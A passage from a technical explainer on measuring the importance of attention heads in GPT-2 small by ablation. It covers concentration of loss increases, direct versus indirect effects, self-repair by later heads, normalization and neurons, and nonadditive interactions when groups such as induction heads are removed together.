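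A larger sample would reduce the standard error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of texts. The 3,000 OpenWebText documents that McDougall and colleagues used would reduce it by a factor of almost ten if ΔL varied as much between documents as between these sequences. Longer sequences might also change the result, because no token in the Pile sample has more than 255 tokens before it, while GPT-2 small can use up to 1,023. Induction heads depend partly on L4H11 to find earlier text to copy, and short sequences contain less text to copy, so removing L4H11 might increase the loss more in long documents.

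It is also unclear whether 0.03 nats is high for a head in the middle of the model. Wang compared L4H11 with randomly chosen heads from the same layer, but reports only how removing those heads affected copying. In the story experiment, most heads changed the loss by less than 0.07 nats when ablated. By that rough standard L4H11 is unremarkable, although the two experiments used different texts and ablation methods.

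The problem is worse for L3H0. With 100 sentences, a change of 0.005 nats is distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation between sentences is below about 0.025 nats. The true effects behind the negative values in the table could easily be zero. If researchers test all 144 heads at the usual 5% threshold, about seven will appear significant by chance even if none has any effect.

### Measuring concentration

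With a full list of loss increases, there are two useful ways to describe how concentrated the damage is. The first is the share held by the top k heads. Sort the heads from the largest ΔL to the smallest, and then

share(k) = (ΔL₁ + … + ΔL_k) / ΣΔL

where the sum in the denominator runs over all 144 heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for a different model with 448 heads, where the effect of each ablation was on how the model used names, not on its loss. The top ten heads held 29% of the summed positive effect and the top twenty held 44%.

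The share depends on the choice of k. The effective number of heads avoids this:

N = (ΣΔL)² / Σ(ΔL²)

If n heads have the same positive ΔL and the rest have zero, N equals n, so N is 1 when one head accounts for all the damage. Squaring gives large values more weight, so N falls quickly when a few heads dominate.

Suppose that in an invented model, removing one head raises the loss by 0.28 nats and removing any one of the other 143 raises it by 0.01. The increases add up to 0.28 + 1.43 = 1.71 nats, so the top head accounts for 0.28/1.71 = 16% of the total. The squares add up to 0.0784 + 0.0143 = 0.0927, so the effective number is 1.71²/0.0927, or about 32. The damage is as concentrated as if about 32 heads shared it equally, even though all 144 contribute.

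The same arithmetic gives very different results after small changes. All of the following cases are invented:

| Loss increases (nats) | Sum | Top head's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head at 0.28, 143 at 0.01 | 1.71 | 16% | 32 |
| One head at 0.28, 143 at 0.005 | 0.995 | 28% | 12 |
| One head at 1.25, 143 at 0.01 | 2.68 | 47% | 4.6 |
| One head at 0.28, 100 at 0.01, 43 at −0.01 | 0.85 | 33% | 7.8 |
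| One head at 0.28, 71 at 0.01, 72 at −0.01 | 0.27 | 104% | 0.8 |

The second row lowers each of the small heads by 0.005 nats, which a sample of a few thousand tokens might not detect. This reduces the effective number from 32 to 12. The third row replaces L0H10's value of 0.28, which comes from misreading its scores, with the correct one, and the invented model goes from moderately to highly concentrated.

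In the last two rows, removing some heads lowers the loss, so their effects are negative. Negative values reduce the sum but add to the sum of squares, so the top head's share rises and the effective number falls, even though no effect has become larger. If the negative values cancel nearly all of the sum, the top head's share can exceed 100% and the effective number can drop below one, which makes both measures meaningless.

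One solution is to use only the positive effects and report the negative ones separately. *Deneb-Vritra* does this, giving separate positive and negative sums for each layer. But this biases the result when the measurements are noisy. Suppose that 143 heads have no effect at all, and that sampling error gives each a measured ΔL with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats. About half will come out positive by chance, and these will add up to about 0.29 nats on average, as much as the effect of the top head in the example. That head would then appear to account for half of the damage when it really accounts for all of it. A concentration figure therefore needs an error estimate for the heads with small effects as much as for those with large ones.

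The published results for GPT-2 small barely constrain how much of the total effect comes from a few heads. If each of the 137 heads in Ryu's footnote raised the loss by just under 0.07 nats, together they would account for 9.5 nats, over seven times as much as L0H10. But L0H10 could account for most of the total if their effects were close to zero. The histogram shows that one head had a far larger effect than most of the others on one story, but calculating the top ten heads' share or an effective number of heads would require the 144 values behind it.

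### Do heads in layer 0 cost more?

L0H10 is in the first layer, which may explain why removing it has such a large effect. Its output feeds into all 12 MLPs and all 132 heads in later layers, while a head in layer 11 has only one MLP after it before the final normalization. Removing an early head therefore changes the input to far more of the model.

This alone doesn't give a head a large effect, because it applies to every head in layer 0, and some of them matter much less than others. Removing L0H1 raised the loss by 0.037 to 0.054 nats, not much more than removing L4H11 did. Only about seven heads in the whole model changed the loss on the Andersen story by more than 0.07 nats when removed, so at least five of the twelve heads in layer 0 must have had smaller effects.

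An experiment on a much smaller model helps to separate the effect of a head's position from the effect of what the model has learned to do with it. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each head in a model with four layers of four heads, before, during and after a sudden improvement in training. Before the improvement, zeroing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. Midway through it, zeroing one layer 0 head raised the loss by 1.41 or 1.72 nats, depending on the version of the task. The increase was 1.0 to 1.3 nats for the other layer 0 heads and only 0.1 to 0.14 nats for heads in layer 1. By the end, it was between 3.1 and 3.7 nats for every layer 0 head.

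The layer 0 heads came before the same three layers at every stage, so their position alone can't explain the change. Removing them did more damage once later layers had learned to depend on them. The paper attributes the final values to these heads' role in reading the input tokens. That model is tiny and has few other heads that could replace a removed one, so we can infer little about GPT-2 small from the size of the effect.

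Wang provides some evidence about which parts of GPT-2 small are set up to read from layer 0. The method compares the directions in the residual stream that one component writes to with the directions that another reads from. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, the strength of their connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 when the reader ignores everything the writer produces. For randomly oriented matrices in a stream of 768 numbers, C² would average 1/768, and this serves as the chance level.

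On this measure, layer 0 heads connect strongly to the heads of layers 10 and 11 and to the final output matrix, but their connections to the heads of layers 1 to 7, and to the MLP of their own layer, are mostly weaker than chance. Wang also finds that layers 0 and 1 mostly contain "broadcasting" heads, whose output many later heads read. These results are compatible because they use different baselines. The second counts only pairs whose connection is exceptional for their type and distance apart, and a head can have several of those while most of its other connections are weak.

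The map shows what the weights allow, but Wang acknowledges that it doesn't show what information the model moves on a particular text. It makes it plausible that a layer 0 head influences the end of the network, but it doesn't explain why removing L0H10 would worsen the model's predictions so much more than removing its neighbours.

The 1.25 nats could reflect the loss of information that L0H10 supplied or general disruption from its absence. Zeroing the head also removed its average output, which in layer 0 shifts the input to nearly everything that follows. The verbs became harder to predict in every type of sentence, which is consistent with general disruption but also with losing information that is useful in most sentences.

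For L0H1, by contrast, Balogh left the head's average output in place. The loss still rose, so at least some of the damage probably came from missing information. The increase was slightly larger in sentences without a repeated word, although this head attends to repeated tokens about 146 times as strongly as it attends from unrepeated tokens to random earlier positions. The difference could be noise. If it is real, either later layers use the absence of a repeat or the head does something besides detecting repeats.

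Running mean ablation on L0H10 with the same story would largely settle the question. If the increase fell from 1.25 nats to a few hundredths, most of the original damage would have come from removing a constant. If it stayed near 1.25, the damage would more likely have come from losing the head's response to the text. A pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used on other models, could then show how much of the damage occurs because later heads attend to different positions.

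Until someone runs these tests, 1.25 nats is best read as the cost of deleting L0H10 outright on that story.

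## Direct effects, indirect effects and compensation by other heads

Deleting L0H10 raised the loss on the Andersen story by 1.25 nats. This is the head's total effect, because deletion removes the head from every path. It combines the direct effect of the head's output on the logits with the indirect effect through later heads and MLPs, whose outputs change when the head is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how these terms from causal inference apply to language models.

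When a head is ablated, later components sometimes change in ways that offset the damage. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make the head's total effect much smaller than its direct effect.

### Ablating one path at a time

To ablate only a head's direct path to the logits, a researcher runs the intact model and saves the output of every component. These outputs add up to the vector that enters the final normalization. The researcher then replaces the head's output in that sum with the head's mean output and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs of later heads and MLPs still reflect the head's real output, but the logits no longer receive it directly.

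To ablate only the indirect paths, the researcher replaces the head's output with its mean and lets later components recompute their outputs. The researcher then puts the head's real output back into the sum just before the final normalization.

Let L(a, b) be the loss when the logits directly receive a and later components receive b, where each is either the real output h or the mean μ. Then

direct effect = L(μ, h) − L(h, h)

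indirect effect = L(h, μ) − L(h, h)

total effect = L(μ, μ) − L(h, h)

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. The difference is an interaction term:

total − direct − indirect = L(μ, μ) − L(μ, h) − L(h, μ) + L(h, h)

This term is negative if later components make up for the missing direct contribution. Measuring the two paths separately can't reveal the term, because each experiment leaves one path intact.

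### Copy suppression in L10H7

McDougall and colleagues applied this method to L10H7, one of the negative heads. They call the head's main function copy suppression and describe it in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token.
3. L10H7 lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

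They found evidence for the last two steps in the weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall most. When the residual stream contains a prediction of a token, the head's attention score is highest for that token in 95.7% of cases. Both calculations use idealized inputs. On real OpenWebText passages where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

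They also tested how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism could reproduce. They stripped L10H7's output of everything except its suppression of the tokens it attended to, and allowed this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. If D is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, the share explained is

1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(mean ablation of the direct path)

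The result was 76.9%. It applies to the direct path only.

L10H7 also suppresses close relatives of the attended token, such as "prison" after "prisons", which may account for some of the remainder. McDougall and colleagues also found that the head's attention depends on information in the residual stream other than the predicted token, but they could not identify that information.

### What each path contributes to the loss

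The following figures come from mean ablation on OpenWebText. The description of the experiment doesn't give a sample size.

| Path from L10H7 replaced with its mean | ΔL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Direct path to the logits | +0.0102 |
| All indirect paths | +0.0016 |
| All indirect paths except the one through L11H10 | +0.0008 |

L10H7's direct path accounts for over six times as much loss as its indirect paths. Half of the indirect effect depends on L11H10, the negative head in the next layer, which also suppresses copying but does so less once L10H7 has lowered the token's logit. In the indirect-path experiment, L10H7 still lowers the logit, but L11H10 receives only L10H7's mean output, so it suppresses the token again and the logit falls too far. Restoring the connection between the two heads prevents this and halves the loss increase. The KL divergence hardly changes (0.0030 versus 0.0032),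 so the connection affects the accuracy of the altered predictions more than how far they move.

L10H7's total effect is probably less than 0.0118 nats, the sum of its two path losses (0.0102 and 0.0016). If the head were removed from every path, the copied token would still be strongly predicted at L11H10, which would then suppress it more than usual and make up for some of the lost suppression. The chart of path losses does not show the effect of removing both paths together.

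A footnote in the same paper conflicts with the 0.0102 figure. In a passage about the average loss increase from mean-ablating direct effects, it gives values above 0.05 for ten of the twelve heads in layer 10, including L10H7. That threshold is about five times the value in the chart. The footnote has the same wording in the 2023 and 2024 versions, and both plot the path losses on an axis that runs only from 3.03 to 3.044 nats, too short to show an increase of 0.05.

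A misplaced decimal point could explain the discrepancy, since 0.0102 is above 0.005. The footnote might also refer to a different quantity, such as the average absolute change. The charted value is safer to use because its baseline and axis agree with it. The footnote is not good evidence that nine other heads in layer 10 have direct effects above 0.05 nats.

### The benefit is concentrated in a few tokens

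Half of L10H7's loss-reducing effect comes from the 5% of completions (individual next-token predictions) that benefit most. Removing the head's direct path must therefore raise the loss on those completions by at least 0.10 nats on average, about ten times the average of 0.0102 nats across all completions.

McDougall and colleagues sampled completions from this top 5% and found that 80% of them were copy suppression. A completion counted if a token from the text was among the ten strongest predictions before L10H7, was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

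On individual completions, L10H7 has a harmful direct effect almost as often as a helpful one. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. The direct effects of L8H10 and L9H5 are harmful on most completions but lower the average loss.

A hypothetical example shows how a useful head can often raise the loss. Suppose the model gives a copied token a probability of 60%, and a negative head lowers this to 50%, raising the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. If the copied token is right, the loss rises by ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 nats. If another token is right, the loss falls by ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 nats. When copying is right half the time, the head lowers the average loss on these tokens by only 0.02 nats, although it changes the loss on each one by about 0.2 nats. If this situation arises at one position in ten, the head lowers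 the average loss over the whole text by 0.002 nats.

L10H7's effect on the model's confidence fits this pattern. The intact model's probabilities are slightly too high overall, and removing the head's direct effect makes them too low. This may seem odd, because the head lowers confidence in particular tokens. McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect on calibration may be incidental.

<br>

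A ΔL near zero can mean that a head does little or that its large gains and losses cancel. Averaging the absolute change in loss avoids this cancellation. For L10H7, a version of the head stripped down to copy suppression recovers 82% of the net effect on loss but only 45% of the absolute effect. Copy suppression therefore accounts for most of the head's average benefit, but less than half of how it changes the loss on individual tokens.

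### Early evidence of compensation

The first known example of self-repair was the backup heads' response to the removal of the name-movers. McDougall and colleagues later measured how much each downstream head contributed to the recovery. If a head contributes x to the logit difference in the intact model and y after the ablation, its share of the repair is (y − x) divided by the sum of (y − x) over all downstream components.

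L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the repair. In the intact model, the name-movers predict the correct name and the negative heads partly suppress it. Without the name-movers, there is less to suppress, so the negative heads do less damage. (The text says that the experiment removed all three name-movers, but the chart's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the chart includes the third, L10H0, among the heads that respond.)

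Backup heads contribute little to the correct name's logit in the intact model because the name-movers' output reduces their attention to that name. When that output is removed, they attend to the name more and raise its logit. Removing only the predicted name's direction from the output has little effect on most backup heads, so they seem to respond to some other part of it.

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour outside the naming task, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, 15 per ablation. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the change in that logit after the ablation.

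For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct contribution implied, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. This was unexpected, because ablation could also disrupt later layers and so add to the damage. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. Late MLPs that normally lowered the top token's logit also lowered it less.

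They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The compensation was partial, and the ablations still did damage on average. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might lead it to develop backups, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. Removing a whole layer of a much larger model is a far bigger change than removing one head from GPT-2 small, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to single heads in GPT-2 small.

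### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the same thing happens when a single head is missing and the text is not a special task. They used resample ablation and measured the logit of the correct next token, which they centred by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. Their definition of self-repair is

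Δlogit = ΔDE + self-repair

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. A head's output on an unrelated text usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so ΔDE is close to the negative of the head's original direct effect.

For example, suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the correct logit and resampling reduces this to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.4, self-repair is 0.6. If it falls by 1.5, self-repair is −0.5, because later components depended on the missing output and made the prediction worse. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

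The self-repair measurements used 1 million tokens of the Pile for the Pythia models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and smaller samples for other models. A head typically has a large direct effect on few tokens, so the figure for each head is the average self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. This reduces noise, but the result describes the head only on the tokens where it most directly favours the correct prediction, so it can't be converted into the share of ΔL that self-repair hides on the full text.

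Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though the amount varied widely between heads in the same layer. The results for each head are in charts without printed values, so there is no exact repair figure for any head in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda define breakage but don't say in which layers it occurs. It seems more likely in early layers, where more components depend on each head.

The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the original direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was ablated. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the logit changed after ablation. One of these heads had substantial direct effects, which suggests that later components sometimes compensated for nearly all of the lost effect.

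### Repair by normalization

The final normalization produces part of the repair, without any response from other heads or MLPs. It subtracts the residual stream's mean, then divides the resulting vector by a scale S proportional to that vector's length. Removing a head's output often shortens the vector, because the output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Dividing by a smaller S then enlarges everything that remains.

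If no other component responds, and S′ is the scale after the ablation, the change in the correct token's logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 1.0 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 1.0 = −0.82 instead of −1.0, so normalization repairs 18% of the direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio was above one on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. In GPT-2 small, zeroing L11H3 changed the scale much more than mean or resample ablation did, but all three methods had similar effects for another head in the same layer. Zeroing a late head can therefore produce more self-repair than the other methods, although zero ablation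 is usually criticized for exaggerating damage.

Across models, normalization repaired about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100% before averaging, as the raw ratios were sometimes enormous. They note that the result could partly reflect normalization repairing more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. In places they also call the 30% a share of all self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.

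A higher logit for the correct token also doesn't guarantee a lower loss, because normalization rescales the competing logits too. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the correct one has a logit of 10 and the wrong one 12. Multiplying both by 1.02 raises the correct logit by 0.2, which counts as self-repair. But the gap grows from 2 to 2.04, and the loss rises from 2.13 to 2.16 nats. These results therefore show that later processing offsets changes in the correct token's logit, but they are only indirect evidence of how much it offsets changes in loss.

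### Repair by neurons

MLPs can compensate in much the same way as negative heads. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If the head's output disappears, the neuron may stop subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

They looked for this in the last MLP of four models, including GPT-2 small, where they ablated L9H11. A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. In GPT-2 small, the neurons that repaired the most usually had a negative effect on the correct token in the intact model, as anti-erasure would predict. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron repaired at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

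The share of all repair that comes from anti-erasure is not known precisely. About 60% of the neurons in the last MLP barely changed, but the other 40% made many small changes that partly cancelled out, so the contributions of the top few neurons can add up to more than the layer's entire repair. The most helpful neurons also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

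### A reaction or a standing response?

Copy suppression and anti-erasure don't require the model to detect damage and react to it, although the term "self-repair" suggests that it does. A component that opposes a signal will oppose it less when the signal is weaker. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this explains self-repair more generally.

They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the signal for the answer. They then varied this signal in steps, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. A dose λ of +1 left a neuron at its normal value, 0 set it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gave it the value for the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured how much a later component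 contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A component's contribution would follow a straight line if it always responded in proportion to the signal, but would stay flat and then rise if the component switched on only after serious damage. Of the 81 components that the chosen neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component contributed more as the signal weakened. The lines also predicted results at intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

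Of the ten GPT-2 small heads tested on the indirect-object task, seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes, and three did not. The test included only heads that the intervention could reach.

The rule could even cover a backup head that appears inactive in the intact model. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the head contributes 0 at a dose of +1 and 0.5 at a dose of 0. The weights already encode this response, but the head would appear to switch on if we compared only the intact and ablated models.

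This is good evidence that compensation need not be a special emergency mechanism. It is weaker evidence that all self-repair has a single explanation, because the experiments covered two narrow tasks and measured the preference for the right answer instead of the loss. In the four larger models, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. That doesn't contradict the earlier 30% figure, since swapping a neuron's value between two nearly identical statements may hardly change the length of the residual stream.

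*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one after another, choosing heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression weakened. After the tenth removal, almost no copy suppression was left, so weakening it further could not have offset much more damage.

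The same study compared a full ablation of the retrieval heads with one that removed only their direct input to selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more after the full ablation but hardly changed when they lost only the direct input, so they must depend at least partly on signals that reach them through other components. This makes it harder to predict compensation from the connection between two heads alone.

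### Reading a small ΔL

If removing a head barely raises the loss, the head may be unimportant on that text, or later components may have compensated for its removal. Comparing the head's direct effect on the loss with its total effect helps distinguish these cases, provided both are measured on the same text with the same ablation method.

| Direct effect on loss | Total ΔL | Most likely reading |
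|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The head matters little on average, its gains and losses cancel, or other components can replace what it supplies to later layers |
| Large | Small | Later components repaired much of the loss |
| Small | Large | The head matters mainly through later components |
| Large | Large | The head matters, and any repair was incomplete |

Ablating L10H7's direct path changes the loss by only 0.0102 nats because the head has its largest effects on few tokens and hurts predictions on many others. Later heads and MLPs couldn't have compensated, since a direct-path ablation keeps their outputs fixed. Only the final normalization could have offset any of the damage.

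L0H10 seems to belong in the third row. According to the footnote with the doubtful threshold, every head in layers 0 to 8 except L8H10 has a small direct effect, but deleting L0H10 raised the loss by 1.25 nats. The two measurements used different texts and ablation methods, but such a large increase seems unlikely to have come mainly from the direct path.

The position of L4H11, at 0.03 nats, is less clear. It is a previous-token head and works largely by supplying information to induction heads, so it could be important even if its direct effect were small. Rushing and Nanda report informally that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for previous-token and induction heads, but their method measures only the repair of direct effects. Other heads might still supply the same information. Wang found that removing a model's five strongest induction heads never completely eliminated its ability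 to continue repeated text.

Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation can still find the most important components because self-repair is incomplete, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after substantial compensation. This argument is weaker for the many heads with a ΔL of a few hundredths of a nat or less. If self-repair hides half of one head's effect and none of another's, their order can easily reverse.

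## Removing groups of heads together

Single-head results are also a poor guide to what happens when several heads go at once.

### Why the costs don't add up

Like the two identical circuits described earlier, two heads that can each do the same job may look useless when tested one at a time, yet be costly to remove together. If one head works only through the other, removing both may cost no more than removing either, so adding their separate costs overstates the damage. For two heads, A and B, the interaction term measures how far the pair departs from simple addition:

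I(A, B) = ΔL(A and B) − ΔL(A) − ΔL(B)

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such arrangements as logic gates. With invented losses in nats, the three types look like this:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Sum | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either head can do the job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| AND: the job needs both heads | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
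| ADDER: each head does its own part | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute incomplete circuits to OR gates, where any one of several heads is enough to perform a function, because standard search methods often find only some of those heads.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that two heads can replace each other, because loss is not a linear function of the logits. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, that the correct one leads by 4 logits, and that each head contributes 2 of them. The intact loss is 0.018 nats. It rises to 0.127 without one head and to 0.693 without both. Each head alone has a ΔL of 0.109, but together they have a ΔL of 0.675, about three times the sum. Each head's contribution stays the same when the other is removed, but the second removal raises the loss more because the first has already halved the lead.

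Larger groups have more interactions. The increase from removing three heads together is the sum of three single-head increases, three pair interactions and one interaction among all three. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so measuring every interaction quickly becomes impractical. Interactions also limit what the concentration measures for single heads can show, because the sum of all 144 single-head increases is not the increase from removing all 144 heads together. A head's share of that sum is therefore not its share of the total damage.

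### Name-movers and their backups

The name-movers and backup heads are the best-documented OR gate in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroed them on the indirect-object task, first separately and then together. The intact model's logit difference between the two names was 2.57, and the ablations reduced it by the following amounts, averaged over four sets of prompts:

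| Heads removed | Sum of separate reductions | Reduction when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The drops in performance from removing heads roughly add up within each type but not across the two types, because each type can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Removing the eight backup heads lowers performance by 0.30 when the name-movers are in place and by 1.02 when they are already gone (1.30 for removing both types minus 0.28 for removing the name-movers alone). For a random set of 11 heads, the drops were approximately additive.

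Gong and colleagues used this change in effect to search for backup heads. They removed the name-movers, measured how much each remaining head now affected the model's predictions, and subtracted that head's effect in the intact model. The difference reflects all of the head's interactions with the name-movers, so they didn't have to be measured individually. Ranked by this difference, a randomly chosen backup head came above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 50% expected by chance.

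Heads earlier in the circuit seem harder to replace. Removing the S-inhibition heads together reduced the logit difference by 1.31, and removing the induction heads reduced it by 1.34. Both reductions were larger than the one from removing all 11 name-movers and backups, probably because the name-movers and backups both use information from these earlier heads.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar pattern across all 45 pairs of ten heads from the same task. Pairs of name-movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads were mostly redundant. The pair that depended most on working together was L5H5, an induction head, and L7H3, an S-inhibition head.

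These results all measure the choice between two names, and removing heads together could have a quite different effect on loss on ordinary text. Wang measured both copying and loss on ordinary text for one large group of heads.

### How Wang chose the heads

Wang grouped the heads using only the model's weights, in four steps:

1. For every pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculated the connection strength C between the earlier head's output and the later head's queries, keys and values. With 9,504 pairs, this gave 28,512 possible connections.
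2. A statistical test kept the 1,051 connections that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers between the heads. The threshold was meant to limit false positives to 5%.
3. Two heads counted as linked if at least one of their three connections passed the test, and more connections made a stronger link. This joined 133 of the 144 heads into a single network.
4. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce, divided the network into groups of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads.

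The algorithm is partly random, so Wang ran it ten times. Nine runs produced five groups and one produced six. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, the first run's agreement with the others averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.67. So the broad division is stable, but some heads change groups from run to run.

Wang identified the induction heads separately, by measuring how strongly each head showed the induction attention pattern on repeated blocks of random tokens. The top five were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. Only L5H5 and L6H9 are also on the indirect-object study's list of induction heads. In every run, all five fell into the same group, along with the name-movers L9H6 and L9H9. In the run Wang used for the ablations, this group had 30 heads, including L4H11.

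### What the group ablation found

Wang measured copying with 32 prompts, each with 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the loss on the first block minus the loss on the repeat. The intact model's loss was 12.61 nats on the first block, worse than guessing uniformly, because random tokens are unlike its training text. Its loss on the repeat was 0.21 nats, so the gain was 12.40 nats.

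Wang used the same ablation method and Pile sample as for L4H11 alone, but took the averages for the copying test from repeated random blocks. For each set of heads, Wang also ablated five random sets that had as many heads in each layer as the original set.

| Heads removed | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Random sets, median | Random sets, maximum | ΔL on the Pile (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
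| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | +0.09 |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | +0.03 |
| Group without induction heads or L4H11 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | +0.21 |
| Group without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | +0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | +0.51 |

Removing the whole group nearly eliminated copying. The loss on the repeated block rose from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, while the loss on the first block fell slightly, to 12.41. Removing the random sets did little damage, so the effect depends on which heads are removed, not just how many.

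The 24-head result is less convincing because removing one of the random comparison sets eliminated 36.1% of the gain, far more than removing the 24 heads did. That random set may have included some of the induction heads by chance.

The five induction heads are important for copying, but 39.2% of the gain remains without them. Removing the other 25 heads as well leaves only 5.3%, so most of the copying that remains after the first removal depends on those 25. Wang interprets this as redundancy that tests of single heads would miss. In GPT-2 medium, removing the top five induction heads eliminated only 4.7% of the gain, compared with 60.8% in GPT-2 small.

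### Two measures, opposite interactions

On the Pile, removing the five induction heads raises the loss by 0.09 nats, and removing the other 25 raises it by 0.31. Removing all 30 together raises it by 0.51, which is 0.11 nats more than the sum of the separate increases, 0.40. Allowing for rounding, the difference is between 0.095 and 0.125. Wang gives no sampling error for these losses.

For copying, the interaction has the opposite sign. The two removals separately destroy 60.8% and 72.9% of the gain, a total of 133.7%, but removing all 30 heads together destroys 94.7%. The sum is 39.0 points higher because it double-counts damage that either removal can do alone.

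An AND gate would produce this double counting. The other 25 heads include some that the induction heads depend on, such as L4H11, and removing either these or the induction heads can stop the same copying. Once one removal has stopped it, the other has no copying left to stop, because the repeated block is already as hard to predict as any other block of random tokens.

Ordinary text contains few long exact repeats, and the 30 heads also have other functions. For example, L9H6 and L9H9 help to predict names. On some tokens the two parts of the group may be able to replace each other, as in an OR gate. Even if they can't, the second removal can raise the loss more than the first because the loss function is curved.

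Both results can hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2% of a text's tokens need both parts of the group, so removing either part, or both, raises the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. On another 10%, either part is enough, so only removing both raises the loss, by 1 nat. Averaged over all tokens, removing one part raises the loss by 0.04 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 nats, more than the two separate increases combined (0.08). On a text made up only of the first kind of token, removing either part would do as much damage as removing both, so each part's share would be 100% and the shares would add up to 200%.

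The sign of the interaction also depends on how we divide the group. Wang writes that removing the whole group destroys far more of the gain than removing its parts separately does in total. This is true if the parts are the five induction heads (60.8%), L4H11 (1.9%) and the remaining 24 heads (13.5%), which sum to 76.2%, but not if L4H11 and the 24 count as one part.

This happens because L4H11 and the 24 heads interact strongly. Removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9% of the gain and removing the 24 heads alone destroys 13.5%, but removing them all destroys 72.9%. A plausible explanation is that some of the 24 can supply the same kind of information as L4H11, so the induction heads lose it only when all of these heads are gone. On the Pile, removing them all raises the loss by 0.31 nats instead of the expected 0.24. L4H11 would look almost irrelevant to copying in a single-head test, even though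 it seems to play an important part in it.

### Cost per head and the missing control

The induction heads are far more important for copying than the average member of their group, but on ordinary text they cost about the same to remove:

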